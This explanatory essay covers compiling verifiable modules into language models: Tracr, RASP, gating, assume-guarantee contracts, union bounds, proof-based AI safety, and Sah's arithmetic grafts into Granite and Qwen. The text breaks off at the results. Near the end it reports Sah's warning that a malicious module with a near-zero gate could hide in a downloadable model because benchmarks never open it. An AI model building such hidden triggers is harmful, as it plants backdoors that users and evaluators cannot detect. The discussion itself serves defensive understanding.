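# Inserting compiled, verifiable modules into trained neural networks

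## What a compiled module is

A compiled module is a set of neural network weights computed from a program or formula, with no learning from data. Weights are the fixed multipliers and offsets that determine a network's output for a given input. Engineers normally find them by training, which means running the network on examples, measuring its error, and repeatedly adjusting every weight to reduce the error. Nobody picks the individual numbers, and it is hard to tell afterwards what they compute. A compiler instead takes a short program and calculates weights that carry out the program's steps, so whoever wrote the program knows what the network does before running it.

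Compiled modules are of interest for language models because some requests, such as sums, have exact answers. Grafting means inserting a module into a trained language model (the host model) so that it runs in the host's forward pass, the single round of computation that produces the next piece of text. A host with a grafted addition module might add as reliably as a calculator.

### The transformer in brief

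Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so after any layer the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer writes stays unless a later layer cancels it. If two layers write in perpendicular (orthogonal) directions, in the simplest case to different entries of the vector, their results do not interfere with each other.

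Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads working in parallel. A head computes a score for every pair of positions, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and adds to each position a weighted average of what it read at the others. In symbols, with x standing for the residual stream at all positions:

`A = softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ)`, and the head adds `A · x · W_OV`

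The matrix W_QK determines which positions a head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them and in which direction it writes the copy. Feed-forward layers (MLPs) then process each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiply the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final table converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

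Real models also normalise the vector, which means they rescale it before a layer reads it. A common form, RMSNorm, divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies it by a learned constant. Ignoring that constant, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). The layer therefore receives the proportions between entries but not their absolute size, and a 1 stored in one entry shrinks when other entries grow. This is harmless for trained weights, which adapted to it, but it can break a program that stores a 1 and needs to read a 1 back.

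### From program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language limited to operations that attention and feed-forward layers can perform. Every variable in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, `3*indices` on the word "hello" gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

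Two operations together move information between positions. `select` compares two sequences under a yes-or-no condition and returns a square table showing which positions each position reads from. `aggregate` then averages a third sequence over the selected positions. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects the first two and the third selects all three, aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20]. One `select` with one `aggregate` amounts to one attention head. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

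Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, but treated the actual weights as beyond their scope. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler, also called Tracr, that produces those weights. The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and works out every value that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It translates each operation separately into a feed-forward block or an attention head, and assigns these to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It then gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, a direction or set of directions orthogonal to all the others, which the variable keeps through the entire network. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

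Each variable is encoded in its subspace as either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and a 0 in the others ("one-hot"). A numerical variable has a single direction, and the entry in that direction is its value.

### One program, followed through

The running example in *Tracr* (2023) computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

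```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the one-hot token, the one-hot position and some auxiliary entries, including one that is always 1. The other two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start at zero. For example, if the input is x, a, c, x, preceded by the beginning-of-sequence marker that Tracr requires, the entries for "a" and for position 1 are both 1 at the token "a".

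The first source line becomes a feed-forward layer that acts as a lookup table. It reads the token entries and writes 1 into `is_x` at both x's, leaving 0 elsewhere.

The second line becomes the W_QK matrix of one attention head. Positions are one-hot vectors, so multiplying the matrix by one position's vector on the left and another's on the right picks out a single cell, which is the score. The compiler copies the condition into the matrix, with a 1 wherever the position attended to is no later than the one attending to it, and a 0 everywhere else. It then multiplies the matrix by 100. At the token "c", position 2, the scores for the four tokens are 100, 100, 100 and 0. The beginning marker gets 50, so it matters only when a position selects nothing else. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total. The three selected tokens each get a third of the weight, and everything else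 gets less than 10⁻²², which is too small to register in a 32-bit number with about seven decimal digits.

The third line becomes W_OV, which copies the `is_x` direction into the `frac_prevs` direction. At "c", the head averages 1, 0 and 0 and writes one third.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x` after the feed-forward layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on each selected token | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
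| `frac_prevs` after the attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The computation ends when the output stage reads the `frac_prevs` entry. The network has an extra attention layer at the front and an extra feed-forward layer at the end. Both do nothing, but are needed because the network's layers must alternate in a set order.

A specification states exactly what a module must output for every input in a stated domain. This module must output, at position i, the number of x's among positions 0 to i, divided by i + 1. A module's guaranteed domain is the set of inputs on which someone has proved that it meets its specification. For this module, the proof covers every sequence of the tokens a, b, c and x up to the length fixed at compile time, and guarantees the output to within rounding. It does not cover longer sequences or sequences containing a "d". The proof is short because no other layer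 writes to the two working directions and the attention scores can take only a few values.

Tracr compiles some programs only approximately. For functions of numerical variables, it divides the input range into buckets and assigns an output to each, so the specification has to allow for approximation error. RASP's all-or-nothing selection also leaves out the computation that language models mostly do, which is to make some next tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. Lindner and colleagues expected that nobody would ever compile a full language model.

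### Construction, explanation and testing

The argument for what the counting program's weights do comes before the weights exist, but for a trained network it has to come after training. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that argument by reverse-engineering the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and check the proposal.

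Such explanations can be wrong, and compiled programs make it possible to measure how often. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 small transformers whose trained weights follow known RASP programs, told them which components mattered, and asked what each one did. The best agent chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of components. The highest accuracy at naming the overall task was 83%. No agent scored above 0.59 out of 1 on written descriptions of the components. The networks were tiny, averaging about two components each, and the agents did not have to locate the circuit themselves.

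Often there is no explanation of how a network works, and all we know is that it passed its tests, which is weak evidence of the method it uses. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to reverse sequences, and it reached 99.99% accuracy. But its first attention head favoured the last position, whereas their program for the task spreads attention evenly to compute the length.

A module with hand-written weights still needs a proof of correctness. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write addition into small language models as new weights, without training. All ten resulting modules answered all 3,000 test sums correctly, with numbers of up to 30 digits. But the agent's reports on all ten also describe a weakness. The addition can fail when the digits in each of five to eight neighbouring columns, depending on the module, sum to 9, because a carry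 would have to travel too far. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a run of eight begins at any given column about once in a hundred million. Random tests will almost never include such a run, but anyone can type one on purpose. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore calls the modules exact on the test and "not proven exact on every input". The term "compiled" describes where a module's weights came from, while a guarantee requires a separate proof and covers only the domain in that proof.

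### From test bench to deployed model

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools, not to improve language models. Researchers could not tell whether a tool's explanation of a network was right, because they lacked networks whose workings were already known. A compiled network's source code provides the correct explanation to check against. Lindner and colleagues regarded success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a tool, because compiled weights are tidier than any that training produces.

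Researchers still use the compiler this way. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) describes compiling RASP programs for their known circuits, then training more natural-looking networks to copy them. It reports discarding 21 of the 30 candidates because the trained network no longer reproduced its program, an early sign that a guarantee about compiled weights does not automatically carry over to trained ones.

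Lindner and colleagues suggested replacing part of a trained model with a compiled part to check whether researchers had understood the part they took out. A further question is whether the compiled part could stay in a model that people use and still meet its specification. That requires an interface, which translates the host's activations (the numbers flowing through it) into module inputs and the module's outputs into something the host can use. It usually also requires a gate, a computed number that switches the module's contribution on or off, and a trigger, the input pattern that opens the gate. The counting network needed none of this because it had the residual stream to itself. It also had no normalisation and could add constants freely. Sah (2026) points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that neither condition holds in current pretrained models.

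### Fine-tuning, freezing, LoRA and KL divergence

Developers usually fine-tune the models they deploy, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples so that they follow instructions or learn a speciality. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, but developers can freeze some weights, which excludes them from these changes. Freezing a compiled module preserves its weights, though training the rest of the host can still change the module's inputs and how the host uses its outputs.

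LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual cheap alternative to full fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weight matrix W₀ and train a correction to it, so that the layer computes

`h = W₀x + BAx`

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The saving comes from the shapes. A square matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 12,288 rows and as many columns, or about 151 million weights; with an inner width of 4, B and A together have 98,304. After training one can add BA into W₀ and store a single matrix, at no extra cost in running time.

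LoRA is a strong alternative to compiled modules. Hugging Face's developer guide *LoRA Without Regret* cites work at Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. A compiled module should therefore outperform LoRA at something, and inputs unlike the training examples are a natural place to look. Rivadeneira Quintero trained a LoRA on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. In the larger of the two host models, it scored 91.5% on those lengths, 13.0% on 13 to 20 digits and zero on longer sums. The written modules made no errors on their test.

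The remaining worry is damage to the host. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one model's next-token probabilities differ from another's. If the original model gives token v the probability P(v) and the altered model gives it Q(v), then

`KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))`

summed over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original gives them 0.5 each and the altered model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. (Swapping the models changes the figure, here to about 0.37, so it matters which one comes first.) Researchers average it over many positions in ordinary text.

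Rivadeneira Quintero compared a model containing modules for six reasoning tasks with the unmodified host at the same numerical precision. Over 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the KL divergence between their predictions was exactly 0, so the modules had no effect on the predictions for that text. The result doesn't show whether a module answers correctly once its gate opens, or whether the modules change predictions on other text that resembles the trigger.

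## What a guarantee about one module says about the whole system

A proof about a compiled module covers the vectors that go into it and the vectors that come out. People who use a language model deal with neither. They type a question and read an answer, and trained weights do almost everything in between. Suppose a host model contains a module that provably adds any two numbers of up to 30 digits, and someone types "What is 47 + 85?" The proof secures the answer 132 only if all of the following hold:

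- The interface reads the right symbols from the text, here 47 and 85.
- The gate opens for this request, and stays shut for text that does not ask for a sum.
- The numbers lie in the module's guaranteed domain.
- The arithmetic is precise enough that rounding never turns one digit into another.
- The rest of the network neither corrupts the result nor overrides it.

If any of these fails, the system can give a wrong answer even though the module is flawless. For example, if the interface swaps the digits of the second number in 47 + 85, the module receives 47 and 58 and correctly returns 105. If the gate stays shut when it should open, the host answers from its trained weights and may still be right. If it opens when it shouldn't, such as on a parts list that contains "47 + 85", the model may insert an unwanted total. The domain matters even for ordinary-looking sums, because an accurate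 guarantee for Rivadeneira Quintero's addition modules would have to exclude sums with long carries.

A model can print the wrong answer even when the module inside it computes the right one. A transformer picks its next token by comparing scores, and the host's layers add to the same scores as the module. If the module adds 5 to the score of the token "1" and the host adds 7 to the score of "2", the model will probably print a 2. Chat systems also commonly draw the next token at random according to its probability. If each of the three digits in 132 has a probability of 99%, the whole answer will be right about 97% of the time.

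### Contracts between parts

Software engineers have the same problem with any program built from parts, and one of their standard tools for it is the assume-guarantee contract. This is a pair of statements, an assumption A about what a part receives and a guarantee G about what it then does. Under the definition in *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, a run of the system satisfies the contract when

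`A ⇒ G`

which is true whenever G holds or A does not. For the adder, A is "the input vectors encode two numbers in the guaranteed domain" and G is "the output vector encodes their sum".

The adder satisfies this contract when it adds 47 and 58, because it returns the sum of the numbers it received. It also satisfies the contract when it returns nonsense for a 40-digit number, because A is false for that input. A module can therefore always satisfy its contract inside a system that is often wrong.

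To get from the part to the whole, someone must also prove that the rest of the system makes A true. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the simplest rule. If part M₁ has property P whenever A holds, and the remainder M₂ ensures A, then M₁ and M₂ together have property P:

`M₁ ⊨ A → P` and `M₂ ⊨ A` give `M₁ ‖ M₂ ⊨ P`

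Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that whenever the incoming label is "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds. Engineers can check this contract with existing tools. But the label comes from a neural network that looks at camera images, and nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a red light. The researchers therefore take a cluster of training images with the same known label and try to prove only that the network gives this label to every image within a certain distance of the cluster's centre.

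In an earlier test on a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks each have five inputs and 300 hidden units, the method proved 177 input regions safe. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular piece of wrong advice. The guarantees don't cover inputs outside these regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose run-time guards that detect such inputs and switch to a fail-safe action.

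In this example, the brakes correspond to a grafted module and the camera network to the host model. The compiled module is easier to prove things about than the host model, which the assumption depends on and which may have billions of weights. The host model's inputs are sentences, and a sentence's distance from a known example is a poor guide to its meaning. "47 + 85" and "47 + 86" differ by one character but need different answers.

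Researchers in robotics can sometimes work around the missing specification. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which replace the exact behaviour of a vision network with a wider set of possible outputs. If the controller keeps the car in its lane for every output in the set, the car is safe even though nobody knows exactly what the network will output. This works because a car can be a few centimetres from its estimated position and still be in its lane. Exact addition tolerates no error, so a set of possible readings is useful only if it contains just the correct one.

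Text generation adds a complication because a language model reads its own output. After printing the 1 of 132, it reads that 1 back before producing the 3, so the module's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that circular contracts of this kind need a proof by induction over time. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses a suitable form of contract, in which a part may assume A at every time step and must guarantee G at every time step. For a sum, the proof would show that the first digit is right, and then that each later digit is right if the model has printed and reread all the earlier ones correctly.

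Recent work on self-driving cars and robots has the same emphasis. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a proof about one component helps to assure a system only when engineers have also justified its assumptions, its interfaces and every translation between representations. They warn that a translation error can be syntactically valid and still invalidate all later reasoning. Reading 85 as 58 is such an error, because 58 is also a valid number.

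Contracts also limit the work an update causes. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify a whole system again after replacing a learned part if the new part meets the old contract. So after fine-tuning a host around a frozen module, developers would have to recheck only the interface, the gate and the later layers.

### Adding up the failures

Developers usually cannot prove that a trained interface always reads correctly, but they can measure how often it fails. The union bound turns such measurements into a figure for the whole system. Let R be the event that the interface misreads the request and T the event that the gate is wrong. Then

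`P(R or T) = P(R) + P(T) − P(R and T) ≤ P(R) + P(T)`

since the subtracted term cannot be negative. Applying the same step again adds a third event, and so on. If the answer can only be wrong when at least one condition fails, the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the separate failure rates.

Suppose a module is perfect, but its interface misreads 1% of requests, its gate is wrong for 2%, and its result is lost or overridden in 0.5%. If the domain and precision conditions always hold, the system fails on at most 1% + 2% + 0.5% = 3.5% of requests, so the proof and the measurements together guarantee that at least 96.5% of answers are correct. The true figure may be higher, because the same strange phrasing might confuse both the interface and the gate, making their errors overlap, and because the host sometimes gets the sum right without the module. The bound doesn't assume that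 the errors are independent, so engineers can rely on it when they know little about how the failures are related.

Proving the adder correct adds little to the system's 96.5% guarantee. A trained adder that made one mistake in a thousand sums would lower it to 96.4%, while halving the gate's error rate would raise it to 97.5%. The proof matters more when other errors are about as rare as the trained adder's, or when people deliberately search for inputs that break the system.

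Many tasks call a module repeatedly, and one wrong intermediate result can spoil everything after it. *A program logic for union bounds* (2016) has formal rules for this case. The failure probabilities of successive commands add up, and a loop that runs k times, with a failure probability of β each time, fails with a probability of at most k·β. At 3.5% per call, the chance that every call succeeds falls quickly:

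| Number of calls | Guaranteed by the union bound | If each call fails independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 70% |
| 20 | 30% | 49% |
| 100 | no guarantee | 3% |

To guarantee 99% success over 100 calls, the failure rate per call would have to be 0.01%, or 350 times lower.

Real failures tend to cluster. Suppose the interface misreads every number with a comma and no others, and 3.5% of users type commas. Then 96.5% of users can make a hundred calls without an error, and the rest get wrong answers nearly every time. An average error rate doesn't show this difference. *CUBICS* (2026) instead assigns a separate degree of belief in a component's guarantee to each situation, such as the eight combinations of two levels each of rain, wind and time of day. For an adder, the situations might be digits, number words and numbers with commas. *CUBICS* describes how one component's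 guarantees could support the next one's assumptions, but it tests only single components and leaves combining them for later work.

Measured rates also hold only for inputs like those tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

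A system can give fewer wrong answers by declining to answer when a condition fails. Zheng and colleagues recommend that interfaces report "unknown" rather than pass on a doubtful reading. A compiled test can check some conditions exactly, such as whether a number has more than 30 digits, because that depends only on the symbols. Whether 58 was supposed to be 85 depends on what the user wrote and meant, so no formula can establish it.

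### Which requirements have an exact definition

Arithmetic has an exact specification, and so do several other things that people want from language models. A format rule might require every date to have the form year-month-day. A numerical limit might forbid any bank transfer above $10,000, and a logical rule might forbid an order to be both cancelled and shipped. In each case a short program can decide whether a set of symbols complies, so there is a program to compile and an exact property to prove.

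This exactness applies to the symbols, but not necessarily to the text they came from. A rule that nobody should take more than 4,000 milligrams of a drug per day is exact once the drug and the dose are entries in a table. But a chatbot might write "two tablets every three hours". If a tablet contains 500 milligrams, this comes to 8,000 milligrams a day, a number that doesn't appear in the sentence. The interface has to work out, without a formula, which drug the sentence is about, how strong the tablets are and whether the sentence is advice or a warning.

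For aims such as avoiding harm, we lack even the symbols needed to write a formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on what happens after someone follows it, so an exact rule would need a detailed mathematical model of the world. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. An easily measured substitute, such as the absence of certain words, may track harm well in normal use but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

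Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. The specifications of compiled modules belong at level 3, hand-written rules for limited properties. They also observe that a requirement on a whole system can be easier to formalise than one on its parts. Engineers can define a collision exactly, for instance, but not what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. With a grafted module, the part is usually easier to specify than the whole. The module has an exact specification, while the system is required to answer people's questions properly, which is hard to formalise.

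### The debate over proof-based safety

Some researchers want proofs to guarantee much more than a correct sum. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to keep control of AI more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also easy even when finding it was hard, so people could use a proof from an AI they do not trust. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance with agreed rules. They admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise and suggest starting with easier requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

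Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect most of these programs to be neural networks, because language models look too messy inside to verify. They would let networks discover useful algorithms and then have AI rewrite them as ordinary code. A compiled module is an odd case for this plan because it is a neural network with known workings, placed inside a larger network that remains opaque.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a more general scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at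 most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, confidence falls to 37% after a thousand steps.

The main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and nobody has a good enough set of rules for biology or human behaviour. DNA synthesis machines became the test case because Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that requiring such a proof was like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics hold that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body.

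Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a model can be imprecise and still support a proof. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature is always below 50, even if the model gives no exact value. Ammann argues that to rule out infection, one need only check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the comments on Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests a simpler approach in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

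Omohundro's version is feasible because it replaces "harmless" with "on the list", which a short program can check. People must still judge what is harmful, but they do so before the proof begins. Anyone who compiles a rule into a language model can make the same substitution. In both cases, the proof can show compliance with the list but not that the list is right.

Ammann does not regard the approach as promising for safe chatbots, the case closest to this subject, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She sees better prospects in electrical grids, supply chains and software security. Hatfield-Dodds complained in reply that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether proofs are feasible, and to the dangers of general AI when asked why proofs matter. He added that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there were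 a guarantee. His complaint about scope is fair, but his objection to monitoring applies only to unconditional guarantees. Under a contract, the guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor checks whether they still hold, which no proof about the module can do.

Another participant in the discussion, who works on the approach, argued that proofs about each module and each "pipe" between modules would confine errors to the world model and the specification. A module grafted into a language model has a proof about the module itself, but its pipes are trained weights, so errors can arise there too.

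*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The paper defines safety as never making a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. The result concerns fully general systems, and it is still possible to prove that a module adds correctly.

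The best-funded test of these ideas has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led and Ammann now directs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so building better verification tools for them made more sense than training specialised models. In May 2026 the programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, redirected £18 million accordingly. It said that countries were now less likely to agree on "gatekeepers", which would let an AI act only after a proof check. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where specifications are comparatively exact. Verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel had already withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

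In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro named writing the code and proving it correct as the two hard steps. The 2026 thesis predicts that AI agents will do much of that work, and concludes that trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. For compiled modules, easier proofs would not change the 1%, 2% and 0.5% in the worked example. The thesis also notes that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they have. For a language model, that includes knowing whether anyone has fine-tuned it since the developers last checked the assumptions.

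## Computing exact circuits by formula and adding them to a pretrained model

Tracr's counting program ran in its own network, but in November 2026, Sah compiled addition, subtraction and multiplication into two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training any weights. The modules handle positive and negative whole numbers of up to six digits. In Granite, layers 0 to 10 find an arithmetic problem in the text, layers 11 to 29 compute the answer, and layers 30 to 39 output it.

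Tracr's weights would not work in these hosts, which normalise the residual stream and have no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output). The hosts also encode a token's position as a rotation rather than a one-hot vector, and their activations already use every direction of the stream.

### Why one layer cannot make a threshold

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by the same factor, λ, which changes with the text, the token and the layer. Sah reports that λ varies more than 250-fold. Much of this variation comes from a few unusual tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) show in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early layers write very large values into a few entries at these tokens, and the values stay until a late layer cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such tokens reach hundreds or even thousands of times the level of others.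 Normalisation then shrinks everything else at those positions, including anything a module has stored there.

The feed-forward layers in these models are gated, which means that each unit multiplies two readings of its input h:

`output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate·h) ⊙ (W_up·h))`, with `SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e⁻ˢ)`

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

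Suppose a unit must output 1 when a column of digits adds up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The unit has no bias with which to subtract 9.5, so the module includes a constant, a reference entry r₀ = 1, and compares the column sum x with 9.5·r₀. If both matrices compute 20(x − 9.5r₀), each gives 10 for a column sum of 10. Normalisation scales this to 10λ, so the unit outputs 10λ · SiLU(10λ), which is about 100 when λ is 1 and about 0.0008 when λ is 1/250.

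Changing the weights doesn't help, because |SiLU(s)| is never larger than |s|. The output is therefore at most λ² times a fixed number and goes to zero as λ does. Sah concludes that no single layer of this type can produce a clean threshold for every positive λ. If λ has a known minimum, the theorem requires only that the weights be large, but lowering that minimum by a factor of 250 raises the requirement by a factor of 62,500. Sun and colleagues found that the same squaring produces the enormous activations.

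### Cancelling the factor

The ratio x/r₀ survives normalisation, because λ multiplies both numbers. The difficulty is that a gated layer can multiply but has no division. Sah gets round this with an integral. If the layer receives x′ = λx and r′ = λr₀, then

`(12/π²) · ∫ SiLU(−eᵘ·r′) · (−eᵘ·x′) du = x′/r′ = x/r₀`

where u runs over all real numbers. To see why, substitute t = eᵘ·r′. The integral becomes x′/r′ times the integral of t/(eᵗ + 1) from zero to infinity, which equals π²/12.

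Each value of u corresponds to one unit of the layer, with gain eᵘ. Units with a small gain contribute little because their inputs are tiny, and so do units with a very large gain, because SiLU maps large negative numbers to nearly zero. Only a band of units in between contributes much, and a smaller λ moves this band towards higher gains without changing the total.

A real layer has a finite number of units, so the module replaces the integral with a sum. For a carry it uses at most 39 units, each with a gain e^0.55 (about 1.73) times that of the previous one. Five neighbouring units supply over 90% of the total at any time. If λ falls by a factor of 1.73, each unit receives what the unit with the next smaller gain received before, so the total stays the same as long as the range of gains is wide enough. For changes that fall between steps of this size, the spacing causes an error of less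 than seven parts in a million. When the gains were spaced by a factor of 3.9 instead, Granite's accuracy on 150 test sums fell from 100% to 30%.

A threshold takes two layers. The first computes p = s · SiLU(s), where s is a large multiple of λ(x − 9.5r₀), so p is practically zero for a column sum of 9 and positive, though of unknown size, for a column sum of 10. The second layer runs the ladder with p in both places, which gives p/p = 1 whenever p is large enough to register. The compiler chooses the multiple so that |s| is at least 16 even at the smallest λ, which keeps the two cases far apart.

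### Fetching digits from other tokens

To add two numbers, the module must gather digits from different tokens. Granite's attention layers use rotary position encoding (RoPE). Before a head compares two tokens, RoPE rotates pairs of entries in each token's vector by angles proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends only on the distance between the tokens. To fetch the digit three places back, a head needs a high score at distance three and low scores at other distances.

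The compiler can give each of Granite's 64 rotation speeds a weight, which makes the score a weighted sum of cosines. With positive weights, the score at wrong distances is at least 0.61 of the peak, so the head also picks up digits from other places. Sah makes some of the weights negative, which lowers the score to −0.355 or below at every wrong distance within 1,024 tokens. Tokens without data score zero and contribute nothing, so a head with nothing to fetch attends to them. The head also copies the other token's reference entry, and a ladder then divides the digit by that entry to remove the token's λ.

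In Qwen, 24 of the 32 layers replace attention with GatedDeltaNet, a recurrent layer that updates a running memory at every token. The module's weights clear its part of that memory at each token and keep only a window over the preceding three tokens. Several such layers in a row reach up to nine tokens back. Qwen's eight attention layers are unchanged.

### Why the module needs extra width

A module needs entries of the residual stream that nothing else uses. Sah shows that clearing existing entries always introduces some error. The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix measure how much the activations vary along the matrix's main axes. Clearing K directions causes a mean squared error of at least the sum of the K smallest eigenvalues, and in these hosts every eigenvalue is above zero.

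The experiment measured how much the loss matters, which the theorem leaves open. Clearing room inside Granite's 2,560 entries raised its perplexity from 14.3 to 1,743. (A perplexity of N means that predicting the next token is about as hard as choosing among N equally likely tokens.) The module still got 97.5% of the sums right, but the model could no longer finish a sentence containing a sum. Even clearing 48 directions, under 2% of the width, changed the model's predictions at least 43 times as much as adding a whole module in new entries.

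The modules therefore use new entries, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. Width alone disturbs normalisation, because the mean now runs over more entries. The vector (3, 4) normalises to about (0.85, 1.13), but (3, 4, 0, 0) normalises to (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If the host had d entries and the compiler adds K, multiplying the old entries by

`√(d / (d + K))`

restores them. Here that is √(2/4), or about 0.71, and 0.71 × (1.2, 1.6) gives (0.85, 1.13) again. In Granite the factor is 0.83, and without it every old layer would receive inputs 20% too large. In Qwen they would be 41% too large.

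*Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) had already proposed the same rescaling for widening a model partway through training, and proved it exact if the added entries stay at zero. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) shows that an error remains when they don't. A module's entries can't stay at zero because they hold its intermediate results. Sah bounds the relative change in the host's normalised inputs by about ρ/2, where ρ is the squared length of the module's part of the vector divided by the squared length of the host's part. If the module's part is a hundredth as long as the host's, the inputs change by at most about 0.005%.

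All weights between old and new entries are zero, so the two systems affect each other only through the shared normalisation and the final token scores. Qwen's final scores need one more correction because the model uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token. An entry that marks a token as a 7 for the module would therefore also change the final score of "7". To prevent this, the compiler stores each mark twice, with final multipliers of 255 and −255, so that the copies cancel.

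A module should add exactly zero while its gate is closed. To ensure this, the compiler gives SiLU an input of about −307. The true result has a magnitude of about 10⁻¹³¹, which ordinary number formats round to zero. Sah warns that a malicious module could hide in a downloadable model in the same way, since ordinary benchmarks would never open its gate.

### Results

On 1,200 unseen sums, the modules took both models from unreliable to nearly perfect. (A program outside the model that hands the sums to Python scored 100%.)

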